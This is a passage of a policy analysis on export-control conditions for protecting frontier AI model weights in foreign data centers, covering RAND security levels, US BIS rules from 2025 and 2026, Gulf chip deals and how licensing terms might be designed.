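Data diodes, which are physically able to pass data in only one direction, connect the parts. Attackers usually need a two-way connection so they can send a command, read the result and choose the next command. A service that answers questions still needs traffic in both directions, so a facility of this type would need separate paths for questions and answers, and a thief could still try to hide stolen data among the answers. RAND proposes mathematical proofs that the rules for passing data between the parts work as intended. It also proposes giving the hardware as few features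 as possible, since any feature could have a flaw.

In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible, but in 2026 it wrote that operators could already build these facilities with proven technology. The assessment changed largely because the facilities do less than a working laboratory. They run a fixed model with fixed software, few connections and little physical access, which avoids most of what makes SL5 hard for a laboratory. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that the restrictions make them unsuitable for many other uses.

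RAND advises interested parties to begin detailed design and prototyping, which suggests that any cost or opening date given now would be a rough estimate. The design might let an exporting state protect a model abroad for a few sensitive users, but it would not help Site A sell chatbot access across a region.

### How secure the leading laboratories are

Outsiders cannot see most of a laboratory's security, so estimates of where companies stand on RAND's scale rely on judgement. Companies' own statements are easier to date, but they usually describe security goals rather than current security.

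In 2025, Anthropic's policy required certain models to meet its ASL-3 Security Standard, which aimed to make them "highly protected" against weight theft by most attackers, according to the policy text in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). These attackers were activist and criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. Apart from the state programs, the list is close to RAND's OC3. The standard did not cover states that develop new methods for a chosen target, and Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against them later. The 2025 paper criticized Anthropic for describing the resources it would spend only vaguely, without a measurable threshold. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the quoted text reflects its earlier commitment.

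*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025), a paper on how governments might govern AI, estimated that no company met SL3. This could be true even if Anthropic achieved its aim, because a company may stop most OC3 attackers and still lack some of the measures on RAND's list.

In *Security*, an undated talk on data centers and model weights, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that laboratories sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND's list prohibits this at SL2 and above. The speaker did not name any laboratory and expected the practice to fade. The remark suggests that some weaknesses come from everyday habits and would be easy to fix.

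*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns that new AI data centers are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers and that those outside the West will be especially vulnerable. It also argues that companies will spend too little on security, since much of the harm from a theft would fall on their competitors and on national security. That is probably the best economic argument for making weight security a condition of exports.

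IAPS adds that security features are simpler and cheaper to include in a new building than to install later, and sometimes cannot be added later at all. A condition imposed after construction would therefore cost the recipient more than the same condition imposed during planning.

A laboratory's security level can also fall even if its defences stay the same. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort to reach SL5 and expects AI models to make weaker attackers more dangerous. If a criminal group can use a model to find software flaws that only state agencies used to find, measures that stopped OC3 attacks in 2024 may no longer do so.

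### General security standards

Companies already prove their security to governments and customers with certificates and approvals under general standards. An exporting state might prefer to use these because auditors know the standards and many cloud companies already meet them. The Bureau of Industry and Security partly used them in its January 2025 framework.

| Standard | What it covers | Who checks | Place in proposals for weight security |
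|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | Cloud services that handle the US government's most sensitive unclassified data | Independent assessors, with approval by the government | One of RAND's measures at SL4 |
| NIST SP 800-53 | A catalogue of controls for any information system | No certificate of its own; FedRAMP draws on it | The basis of the draft SL5 standard |
| NIST SP 800-171 | Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified US government information | The contractor or outside assessors, depending on the contract | One of RAND's measures at SL3, which also accepts an equivalent |
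| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organization manages information security | Private auditors | Linked to the NIST standards by published comparisons |

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends standards of this kind for developers with unreleased weights. It suggests NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a rough equivalent such as SP 800-172, or the version of SP 800-53 for systems whose failure would do the most harm. It also refers developers to RAND's levels.

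In RAND's lists of requirements, a general security standard is one item among many. FedRAMP High approval meets one of the requirements for SL4, but not the requirements for hardware limits on outgoing data or for keeping weights encrypted while in use. An operator with this approval may not have reached SL3 if it has no software that prevents authorized users from copying the weights.

General standards tend to leave the details to each organization. RAND noted that NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and similar frameworks have moved away from fixed levels so that companies can set their own requirements. SP 800-53 contains many blanks for an organization to fill in, and the draft SL5 standard fills in some of them for model weights.

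| Control in SP 800-53 | General requirement | What the SL5 draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent exfiltration | Stop information from leaving, and test this as often as the organization decides | A physical limit on outgoing data, set by the size of the model |
| Dual authorization | Two people approve actions that the organization lists | Weight operations on the list, with a custodian as one of the two |
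| Authorized software | Run only approved programs | No interactive coding where the weights are, and a signature on all code |
| Device identification | Chosen devices identify themselves before they connect | AI chips prove their identity and software to each other and to remote parties |
| Hardware-enforced separation | Hardware keeps chosen parts of the system apart | The chip keeps the rest of the computer out of its memory |

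A certificate might therefore show that a data center approved its software and tested its defences without showing anything about the weights. FedRAMP specifies some of the missing details itself, but for cloud services in general. A standard meant to cover email, payroll records and customer databases is unlikely to address the protection of terabytes of secret weights that outsiders may query all day.

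*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compares the main general standards with the needs of AI data centers. It covers only data centers that train frontier models and have a single owner and a single user, because each additional type of owner, hardware or use makes the problem more complex. None of the three hypothetical sites fits that description, since the company owns the machines and someone else's model runs on all of them.

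NIST has begun to fill the gap by writing additions to SP 800-53 for AI systems, including their model weights. Its January outline (NIST, 2026) covers predictive AI, such as systems that score or classify, and assumes a system whose failure would do moderate harm. The 2025 profile suggests a higher starting point, high impact, for unreleased weights. A separate NIST draft guideline describes threats to AI data centers and possible solutions.

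Neither project has yet produced a finished standard that auditors can use for frontier weights. A government that wants to rely on existing certificates in the meantime would have to write the terms on weights into the licence.

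## Export rules and deals that have required weight security

The United States has put detailed terms on weight security into its export regulations once, in January 2025. No company had to meet them, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the rule before enforcing it. The text is still worth reading closely, because later licences and deals mention security but few of their terms are public.

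### The January 2025 control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's framework combined a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, a new licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models, and security conditions for the places abroad that would hold either. The bureau wanted companies to store the top US models outside the country "only under stringent security conditions", but it did not want to keep them all at home, because US developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. It did not restrict customers who use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send questions to a model on another company's machines.

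BIS added an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, to its list of controlled items. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. BIS used this count as a rough measure of a model's capability and expected that better measures might appear.

BIS illustrated how to count training operations with a one-layer model. Each item of training data takes about six operations per weight: two to compute an answer and four to work out how to correct the weights. If the same arithmetic held for a full model with a trillion weights, training would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

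BIS set the threshold there because companies already stored the weights of smaller models worldwide, and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts also expected models above the threshold to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

The count included fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer also had to add the operations used to generate that data and, if the other model's weights were secret, the operations used to train it.

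Suppose a company trains a small model with 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of which go to training on the answers of a closed model that took 9 × 10^25. Neither model reaches the threshold alone, but the small one counts as 1.1 × 10^26 and so needs a licence. This was a sensible response to distillation, but it relied on honest reporting, and a company that secretly distills a rival's model would be unlikely to include that model's operations in its count.

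BIS left published weights out of the control. It knew of no open-weight model above the control's threshold and judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. Those benefits included letting small companies and independent researchers build on open models, test them for dangers and develop defences. Developers could also fine-tune a published model and keep the result secret without needing a licence, as long as the extra training stayed within a set limit.

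The exemption from licensing also covered closed models less capable than the best published one, because a thief would have no reason to steal them. The control would therefore have applied to fewer models each time anyone published a better one, even a developer in a country that the United States wanted to restrain.

The treatment of weights that were still controlled depended mainly on where the receiving company had its headquarters. BIS listed 18 trusted destinations besides the United States, among them Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan. It treated Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, including China, as barred.

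| Receiving company or weights | Treatment under the January 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| Company based in the United States or a trusted destination, with a site in any country that is not barred | No individual licence, if the site met the security terms in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of the annex |
| Company based anywhere else | Licence needed, which BIS would normally refuse |
| Published weights, or closed weights less capable than the best published model | No licence under this control |

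BIS explained the strict policy by pointing to the harm a single failure could cause. A terrorist group that obtained the weights of an advanced model could use its full abilities permanently, and it would be hard to stop the weights from spreading further. Direct access to the weights would also make it easier to remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons.

### Weights trained abroad

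The control also applied to weights that had never been in the United States. Export law has long covered some foreign-made goods produced in factories built with US technology. BIS extended this approach to models by treating advanced chips as a major component of a "plant" and the weights as the plant's product. The weights would remain controlled even after further training on other chips.

At the hypothetical Sites B and C, this would have covered any closed model that the national laboratory trained above the threshold. The laboratory could have used the model itself without a weights licence, but would have needed one to send the weights to a partner abroad or to another organization in its own country. Showing them to a researcher from a third country could also have counted as a re-export. BIS exempted regular employees from that restriction only if their organization was based in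 the United States or one of the trusted destinations.

When a cloud company in the United States trained an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a company based outside the trusted destinations, it was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. BIS warned that a provider that did not ask might have helped to break the law.

BIS justified extending its controls abroad by saying that the risk applied "with equal force" to weights made elsewhere with US technology. That is a good argument about the danger, but lawyers dispute whether Congress gave the agency power over another country's models.

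### What a data center gained by accepting the terms

The security terms were in supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the regulations. BIS wrote them for data centers that wanted to become validated end users (VEUs), foreign recipients that BIS approves in advance to receive chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS had opened this status to data centers in a separate rule in October 2024, and the January 2025 rule split it into a national and a universal form.

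The attraction of national VEU status was the number of chips it allowed. BIS measures chips in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of about 16,000. For most countries outside the trusted group, BIS planned to approve licences for a total of 790 million TPP per country from 2025 to 2027, or about 49,000 H100s. A single company with national VEU status could have accumulated as much as 5.06 billion TPP in one country by 2027, or about 316,000 H100s, and these would not have counted against the country's total.

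A company based in a trusted destination could instead seek universal status, which covered sites in many countries. A company with this status could place no more than a quarter of its AI computing power in countries that were not trusted destinations, and no more than 7 percent in any one such country. US companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

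If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval. National status also depended on an arrangement between the two governments, so a foreign data center could have lost it because of a dispute between them.

Two terms in the annex limited what a validated company could do with advanced models, however good its security was. Paragraph 8 allowed it to store controlled weights only in a trusted destination, or at a site elsewhere that a company from a trusted destination owned or operated. If the hypothetical data-center company had sought national status for Site A in a country outside the trusted group, it could not have kept the US laboratory's model there. To store the model in that country, the laboratory would have had to use a site owned or run by a company from the US or another trusted destination. BIS was treating the operator's nationality as a security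 measure, which fits the insider and host-government risks that RAND described, though a local operator might reasonably have seen the rule as protection for US cloud companies.

Paragraph 7 also required a validated company to get special permission before training a model above the 10^26 line outside the trusted destinations, or renting out computing power for that purpose to an organization based outside them. The company could fine-tune such a model within limits and run it for customers. However strong its security, it could not have let the national laboratory train an advanced model at Sites B and C without asking BIS. This condition restricted the company's conduct, and it shows how easily an exporting state can add such a restriction to the same document as a security standard.

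### Paragraphs 14, 15 and 18

These three paragraphs contained most of the security requirements relevant to weights. The requirements also applied outside the VEU program, because an exporter could use the licence exception for trusted companies only if the weights went to a site that met them. A US laboratory would therefore have had to check the security of a site in Paris as well as one in a riskier place. BIS gave companies until January 15, 2026 to comply with the three paragraphs, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule.

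Paragraph 14 dealt with the data center as a whole. It relied on the general standards FedRAMP High and NIST SP 800-53, and added nine controls and several specific duties:

- The company had to put weights, and its proprietary methods for training advanced models, in the highest category for secrecy, accuracy and availability.
- An outside assessor with FedRAMP experience had to confirm compliance every year, and BIS could see the result.
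- The server rooms could have no windows, and parts of the building had to follow the Defense Department's construction rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence.
- Guards had to patrol at all hours, or the site needed intrusion sensors and a response within 15 minutes.
- The company needed hardware and software to detect and defeat tampering, and procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

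The annex mentioned training methods, so it covered some know-how as well as the weights file. The duty on seizure was probably the hardest to meet, because the local government is the party most likely to seize chips in a foreign data center. A company can plan for that, for example by making sure it can erase the weights quickly, but it can hardly promise to resist a lawful order from its own government.

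BIS put its AI-specific rules in paragraph 15. A company had to follow the National Security Agency's published advice on deploying AI systems and keep records of how people used its models. It had to store controlled weights on devices that no other organization used. For every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, it had to work out the rate at which the interface needed to send data for its legitimate purpose, then monitor the outgoing data and cap it at that rate.

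Any interface fast enough to let the weights out within six months had to limit access to a narrow, carefully reviewed API. The 2.8-terabyte model used earlier as an example would take six months to copy out at about 1.4 megabits per second. At four bytes per token, that speed is enough to serve about 900 people at once, each receiving 50 tokens a second. A commercial service at Site A would soon have had more users than that, so in practice the US laboratory would have depended on the narrow API, not on the speed limit.

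The six-month test cleverly adjusted the limit to the size of the model, but it had two weaknesses. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need only a quarter of the time, and BIS did not specify whether a company should calculate with the compressed size. The cap also depended on each interface's legitimate needs and could be very high for a busy service, so Paragraph 15 would have slowed a theft through a little-used maintenance connection much more than one hidden in heavy customer traffic.

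Paragraph 18 required the company to plan how to vet everyone with access to the site or its systems, and to run a program against insider threats. The company could not give unescorted access to people on US sanctions lists, or to people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of a barred country. Those who had worked for companies based in such a country needed extra checks on their remaining ties.

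These exclusions covered China and the other barred countries but not the host country's own intelligence service. A former officer of that service could have passed the employment checks at Site A, although RAND had warned that intelligence services are especially hard to keep out when they operate in their own country. The insider-threat program might have caught someone who was still taking orders from the service, but BIS left the details of the program to the company.

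Several other terms in the annex affected weights less directly.

| Part of the annex | Term | Bearing on weights |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 9 | No support for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other uses that enable human rights abuses | Limits how a recipient may use any model that runs on the chips, including its own |
| Paragraph 11 | Report any unmet requirement, keep records for five years and cooperate with BIS audits | Gives BIS a way to find out about poor security before a theft |
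| Paragraph 13 | No ownership, control or influence linked to barred countries | Keeps out owners who could simply order a copy |
| Paragraph 19 | Loss of VEU status, refusal of chips or licences, and other penalties | Makes future chip supplies depend on good security |
| Closing exemption | Nothing in the annex prevents the intentional publication of weights, data or code | Lets a recipient give away the model it has been guarding |

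Under paragraph 14, the company had to analyse the threats itself and plan accordingly, and BIS did not specify which attackers a site had to stop. An assessor could have confirmed that the site had no windows and that the rate limits were in place without judging whether the site could withstand a foreign intelligence service.

### The "is informed" letters of June 2026

BIS can also require a licence for a named item or transaction without issuing a general rule. It does this by sending a company an "is informed" letter, and the requirement binds only that company.

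BIS sent letters of this kind to Anthropic in June 2026. Anthropic withdrew the affected models worldwide, and access later resumed with conditions. If BIS had enforced the January 2025 rule, it would not have restricted customers' use of a model through an API, so the withdrawal affected ordinary users more widely than that rule was meant to.

A letter can be quicker than a regulation, and BIS can fit it to one model. But the letter only requires the company to get a licence. To make the company secure the weights to a given standard, BIS has to add that duty to the licence or to terms it agrees with the company. Other developers, and the foreign companies that might host their models, cannot plan for such a duty if they have not seen it.

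### Chip licences and deals in the Gulf

After BIS gave up on the January 2025 rule, the Trump administration negotiated directly with governments that wanted large numbers of chips, most prominently the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Their agreements included security promises, but the public versions are short.

| Date | Agreement or approval | Published security term |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Partnership between the United States and the UAE, with plans for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi | The UAE will bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States and protect US technology from diversion |
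| November 2025 | Strategic partnership on AI between the United States and Saudi Arabia | Protection of US technology from foreign influence |
| November 2025 | Commerce Department approval for G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each | Both companies must meet strict security and reporting requirements |

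None of these published terms mentions model weights. The promise to prevent diversion could cover stolen weights if officials read it broadly, but it ordinarily means keeping the chips from barred countries and users. The security requirements for G42 and Humain might include rules like those in paragraph 15, or they might concern only guards, inventories and customer checks. Outsiders cannot tell which, because US law generally keeps the details of export licences confidential.

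Microsoft said in November 2025 that the Commerce Department had approved shipments to its UAE data centers that September, based on updated technology safeguards. That description is too general for outsiders to compare the licence terms with a standard.

In May 2025, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to US companies building data centers there. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centers and offer American-managed cloud services. These accounts suggest that Washington was relying on the approach in paragraph 8, in which a trusted company runs the data center, though neither account sets out a security standard.

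That approach deals with only part of the risk at a place like Site A. If a US company employs the technicians and controls the network, the US laboratory no longer has to trust a local operator. But the host government still controls the police, courts, power supply and land, and its intelligence service can still approach the staff. An agreement between governments can address this better than a company's licence, because only the host government can promise not to interfere with the data center. The published terms contain no such promise about weights.

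The January 2026 policy on certain chips for China and Macau shows that the "security" required by a chip licence can have little to do with preventing weight theft. A data center could carry out the required checks on customers and remote users perfectly and still lose its customers' weights to an intruder.

### The American AI exports program

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which directed the Commerce Department to set up a program to promote exports of complete American AI packages. Groups of companies would propose packages that combine chips, cloud services, data systems, models and applications. Each package must also include measures to secure its models and systems.

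In this program, American companies sell security as part of the product. That could suit a buyer without its own security specialists, since the supplier can build in the protection from the start. But the order sets no level of protection for weights and does not require foreign buyers to accept a standard in return for chips. A buyer that orders only chips gets none of these measures. Companies in the program must still follow export controls, so any duty on the recipient would again have to come from a licence.

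### The rule of November 2026

BIS published its next general rule on November 19, 2026, and it took effect at once. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release that accompanied it, the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Its purpose was to stop companies from getting around chip controls by using computing power in third countries. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that US official documents now use for artificial intelligence.)

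In the rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS made four main changes:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data center that they know will give companies based in barred countries a significant volume of computing power.
- Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to a US company and meets reporting requirements.
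- Chip designers in countries that need a licence have fewer ways to show chip factories that their orders are harmless.
- BIS formally withdrew the January 2025 framework, which it said "has never been enforced".

None of these changes requires anyone to protect model weights. The withdrawal reversed the January 2025 framework's changes, including ECCN 4E091, the licence exception for trusted destinations, national and universal VEU status, and the security annex. This removed both the licence requirement for weights and the published security terms that came with it.

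The new control on remote computing applies above 12 million aggregate TPP, or about 750 H100s. A data center that starts to provide more than this to companies from barred countries needs a licence, even if its chips arrived years ago. BIS gave data centers that were already doing so 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. It made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. It reviews licence applications case by case.

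The threshold makes sense as a limit on training. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. Even running nonstop at their theoretical top speed, the chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations.

Running a stolen model takes far less computing power than training one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 35 of them can hold one copy of a 2.8-terabyte model, and 750 can hold 21 copies. A company in a barred country could therefore rent enough chips abroad to run a stolen model for many purposes while staying well below the remote-computing control's threshold, unless another control applied, such as those on military uses. The remote-computing control does not replace weight security, because it does more to stop a rival from training its own model than from running someone else's.

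### What remains in force

The Export Administration Regulations no longer contain a general duty to protect model weights. BIS can still impose one as a condition of an individual licence, and it may already have done so in unpublished licences. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter saying that it needs a licence, then attach terms when the company applies.

BIS can impose such conditions only if the export needs a licence. The January 2025 rule required a licence for advanced chips everywhere, with exceptions that carried their own terms, and it covered stored weights even in Japan or Germany. Now that the worldwide requirement is gone, BIS can't use a licence to impose security duties on data centers in countries that can receive chips without one. The same is true of US companies in the five newly listed countries if they meet the reporting requirements. Customers and self-interest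 may lead these operators to guard weights well, but the regulations don't require it.

If the hypothetical data-center company is in a country where it needs a licence for its chips, BIS can negotiate security terms for all three sites. The company can no longer look up those terms in advance, because BIS withdrew the only published list. A company planning a new building now has to guess which features a licensing officer will ask for, even though many of them are expensive or impossible to add later.

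## Choosing the level, the scope and the penalty

Licensing officers no longer have a published list to copy, so they have to decide how much security to demand and from whom, whether to require specific measures or a result, when the duty begins, and what the recipient can gain or lose.

### One floor or a rising scale

The simplest condition would set the same security level for everyone who receives advanced chips. Applicants would know the terms in advance, and officials would not have to judge how dangerous each model is. But no single level suits every recipient. A minimum of SL2 would be a small burden for a careful operator, but it protects only against opportunists and would leave a frontier model exposed to insiders and spies. A minimum of SL4 would require a hospital group that runs a model for reading X-rays to encrypt the weights during use and investigate its investors.

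A security level that rises with the model's capability avoids that waste. The January 2025 control moved in this direction by covering only closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A rising level is easy to apply at the hypothetical Site A, because the US laboratory knows its model before sending it abroad. At Sites B and C, the chips arrive before the national laboratory has trained anything. A licence could require a modest level from the first day and a higher one before any training run above a stated size begins. Washington would then depend on the laboratory to be honest about its plans.

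A draft US rule that Bloomberg reported in March 2026 based its requirements on the number of chips ordered, which officials can count more easily than they can measure capability. According to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*, an order of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or their equivalent would have gone through a simplified process. A larger order would have needed advance approval and a licence. At 200,000 chips, the buyer would also have had to invest in American AI data centers and possibly accept on-site inspections, and final approval might have depended on national security assurances. The government withdrew the draft before issuing it, according to an analysis from China's Fudan University.

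The security level should depend on the most valuable weights at a site, because the number of chips is a poor guide to what could be stolen from it. Thirty-five H100s have enough memory for one copy of a 2.8-terabyte model, so 1,000 could hold 28 copies, yet the draft would have put an order of that size in its lightest tier. A small host with one valuable model needs more protection than a large one that runs only published models. The chip count is a fair guide to what a recipient could train, so it should be used only to identify sites that might train something valuable later.

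A state can also vary the terms by destination. Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a strategy in which the United States would share advanced AI with a club of close allies and use export controls on chips and frontier weights to keep others out. The club would include the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership and probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, but not India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye or the United Arab Emirates. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), would limit joint projects at the frontier to Australia and the United Kingdom. Her precedent is Pine Gap, a top-secret US-Australian base in Australia set up by treaty in 1966.

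Exporting to a country with a friendly government removes one serious danger, that the local intelligence service will pressure the operator. It does not stop a third country's hackers, who can reach a server in Sydney as easily as one in Riyadh. Trusted destinations might therefore deserve lighter terms on ownership and staff, but not on network security.

### What the proposals ask for

Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that the administration has carried many of the abandoned rule's controls and customer checks into individual deals.

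The American Security Project, a US think tank, wants BIS to spell out the security terms for Saudi and Emirati companies, and offers a list by experts at Carnegie as a model. *America's AI Exports Program*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, recommends changing what the United States sells instead. Two Senate bills, the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* and the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), would let "trusted" American companies send chips to most countries without a licence.

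| Proposal | Who it covers | Security term |
|---|---|---|
| Egan | The UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and Brazil | "Proportionate security standards" in return for US computing power |
| American Security Project | Saudi and Emirati companies | US cybersecurity standards and reports on security measures |
| IFP | Countries that are not close US allies | Priority for cloud services that US companies run |
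| GAIN AI Act | Trusted US owners of chips abroad | Physical security, cybersecurity and other measures against diversion of chips |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Trusted US owners of chips abroad | "Reasonable security standards", including remote access, repair and disposal of chips |

None of these terms names a level on RAND's scale or a published standard. "US cybersecurity standards" could mean FedRAMP High or something much lighter. The January 2025 annex named its standards, and no later proposal in the table is as specific. Some vagueness is understandable while nobody has finished a standard for frontier weights, but a company can't design a building to meet a requirement as vague as "proportionate".

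In the longer term, Egan proposes that the United States and its allies agree on security standards for AI data centers through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). A common standard would leave thieves fewer countries with lax security to target, and a host with American and European customers would not have to meet two different sets of requirements. Egan concedes that these bodies are often slow and work by consensus. China also belongs to both, so a standard strong enough to keep out Chinese intelligence would have to overcome any objections from Chinese delegates.

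The two bills include security requirements, but neither mentions model weights. Both would require the American company that owns the chips to keep control of them once they are running, to hold at least half of its computing power in the United States, and to undergo an annual audit or attestation. Entities based in countries such as China could own no more than 10 percent of the company. The GAIN AI Act, from November 2025, aimed its security measures at chip smuggling. The AI OVERWATCH Act, from April 2026, added customer checks and extended the measures to illicit "access" to chips, which covers remote use.

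BIS would write the detailed standards under either bill. It could perhaps argue that an intruder who copies weights out of a chip's memory has gained illicit access to the chip, but that would stretch language Congress chose with smuggling and remote use in mind. The later bill became part of the Senate's annual defense bill in July 2026 (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). If Congress enacted it in the April form, BIS would no longer issue licences to trusted companies for most destinations, so it would have no licence to which it could attach a weight-security condition.

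### Measures or results

Paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of the January 2025 annex mostly listed measures. A data-center manager can budget for listed measures, and an assessor can check them one by one. But attackers can also read a published list, and they will find new methods faster than an agency can amend its regulations.

A condition could instead state a result, for example that the site must be able to stop an attack of class OC3. The operator could then meet the condition in the cheapest way and adopt better technology without asking permission. But nobody can directly observe whether the site could stop such an attack. An operator with no known thefts may be secure, lucky or unaware of a theft. It would also risk officials deciding after a theft that its defences had never been good enough. A foreign company would find that risk especially hard to accept if the same officials were judging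 its next application.

A better condition would combine the two approaches. It would name the class of attack, require a few measures that every secure site needs, and leave the rest to the operator, subject to an outside test. For Site A, the class should be at least OC3, because the operator's technicians are insiders. The required measures might include a limit on outgoing data and a ban on extra copies of the weights. An operator that had those measures in place but failed a mock attack would have to fix whatever the testers exploited, but would not have breached its licence.

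### Before the chips arrive or afterwards

An exporting state has the most influence before it ships anything, and the January 2025 rule applied this to model weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that before anyone used the weights, the exporter had to make sure the receiving site had the required measures in place.

The same approach would be awkward for chips, because an assessor cannot judge network monitoring in a building with no servers. The owner would also have to pay for a finished data center while waiting for approval. A schedule could make each duty apply once the operator can meet it. Walls, doors and shielding have to be ready before the first chips arrive. Staff checks and network monitoring have to work before anyone loads valuable weights. Measures that depend on products still in development, such as stronger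 protection inside the chip, could have a later date.

Site A has a second checkpoint, because the US laboratory sends its model after the chips are running and can refuse to do so. With ECCN 4E091 gone, the government no longer requires a licence for that transfer. To control it, the government would have to add a condition to the chip licence that bars the operator from loading a closed model from outside until an assessor has approved the site.

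Sites B and C have no such checkpoint. A licence could forbid large training runs until the site passes its assessment, but that would give Washington a veto over another country's research. Holding back some of the chips would achieve much the same less intrusively. If the first batch were 3,000 H100s, the laboratory would need more than a year to perform 10^26 operations, even if the chips ran nonstop at their theoretical top speed. The laboratory could begin useful work at once and receive enough chips for a frontier model after the site had passed.

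### A ban or a reward

The state can refuse chips to buyers who don't meet the security standard, or it can allow sales on ordinary terms and offer benefits to buyers who do. The validated end user program took the second approach, offering larger chip allowances.

Rewards cause less diplomatic offence because nobody has to apply for one. But they have no effect on recipients that decide the extra chips are not worth the trouble, whose sites may have the worst security. A sensible combination would be to ban hosting frontier weights below a minimum security level and offer larger quotas and faster licensing to operators that exceed it.

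Both Senate bills would give their licence exemption only to American owners. The hypothetical data-center company could never earn it, however good its security, and would have to keep applying for licences while an American competitor imported the same chips without them. IFP also prefers US-run cloud services, which it considers more secure than sales of hardware alone. That is plausible where the danger is a local operator's staff. But an exemption based on nationality gives a foreign operator no reason to improve its security. The AI OVERWATCH Act would at least have BIS consider extending the exemption to some allied countries.

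The reward could be something other than chips. For Brazil, Egan suggests offsetting restrictions on computing power with cooperation on uses of AI such as farming. She also recommends that the United States promote confidential computing so that foreign customers can keep their data hidden from an American cloud company. The same technology would help keep an American laboratory's weights hidden from a foreign operator. A government that wanted this protection for data would probably find it easier to accept for weights.

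### The same model at ten sites

A condition that covers one site at a time can miss the risk that comes from having many copies. Suppose a US laboratory places its model with ten foreign hosts, and each has a 2 percent chance of losing the weights in a given year. These figures are assumptions, since there is too little public evidence to support an estimate. The chance that all ten hosts get through the year without a theft is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 percent. The laboratory therefore has about an 18 percent chance of losing its model that year, although every host looks fairly safe on its own.

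If one of the ten is careless and has a 10 percent chance of theft, the total rises to 25 percent. The table compares some ways to lower it.

| Hosts and their yearly chance of theft | Chance that at least one loses the weights |
|---|---|
| One host at 2% | 2% |
| Ten hosts at 2% | 18% |
| Nine hosts at 2%, one at 10% | 25% |
| The careless host removed, nine left at 2% | 17% |
| Nine hosts improved to 1%, one still at 10% | 18% |
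| Ten hosts at 0.2% | 2% |

Bringing the careless host up to the others' standard lowers the total risk from 25 to 18 percent. Halving the risk at each of the other nine has almost the same effect but would probably cost far more. An exporting state with little money for inspections should therefore look for the weakest host first, especially since a thief who needs only one copy will do the same.

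The calculation assumes that thefts at different hosts are independent. In practice, hosts that run the same software share its flaws, so thefts would tend to happen together. If the odds at each host stay the same, this overlap lowers the chance that the model is stolen at all, but never below the careless host's 10 percent. If no two thefts ever happened together, the chance would be 28 percent.

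An officer who approves the ten applications separately may reasonably accept a 2 percent risk each time, without anyone having decided to accept the combined risk of 18 percent. To keep the total at 2 percent with ten hosts, the risk at each would have to be about 0.2 percent. A condition should therefore limit the number of places that may hold a given model, or require a higher security level as the number grows. The laboratory could serve several neighbouring countries from one site, though answers would be slightly slower and some governments would complain because they want the machines on their own soil.

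### Objections from recipients

A foreign government could fairly ask why its companies should meet a standard that American laboratories do not. By one 2025 estimate, no company had reached SL3, and export rules barely cover weights that never leave the country. The usual reply is that sites abroad face added dangers, such as a hostile host government. Those dangers justify extra measures abroad, but they don't excuse weak security in American laboratories.

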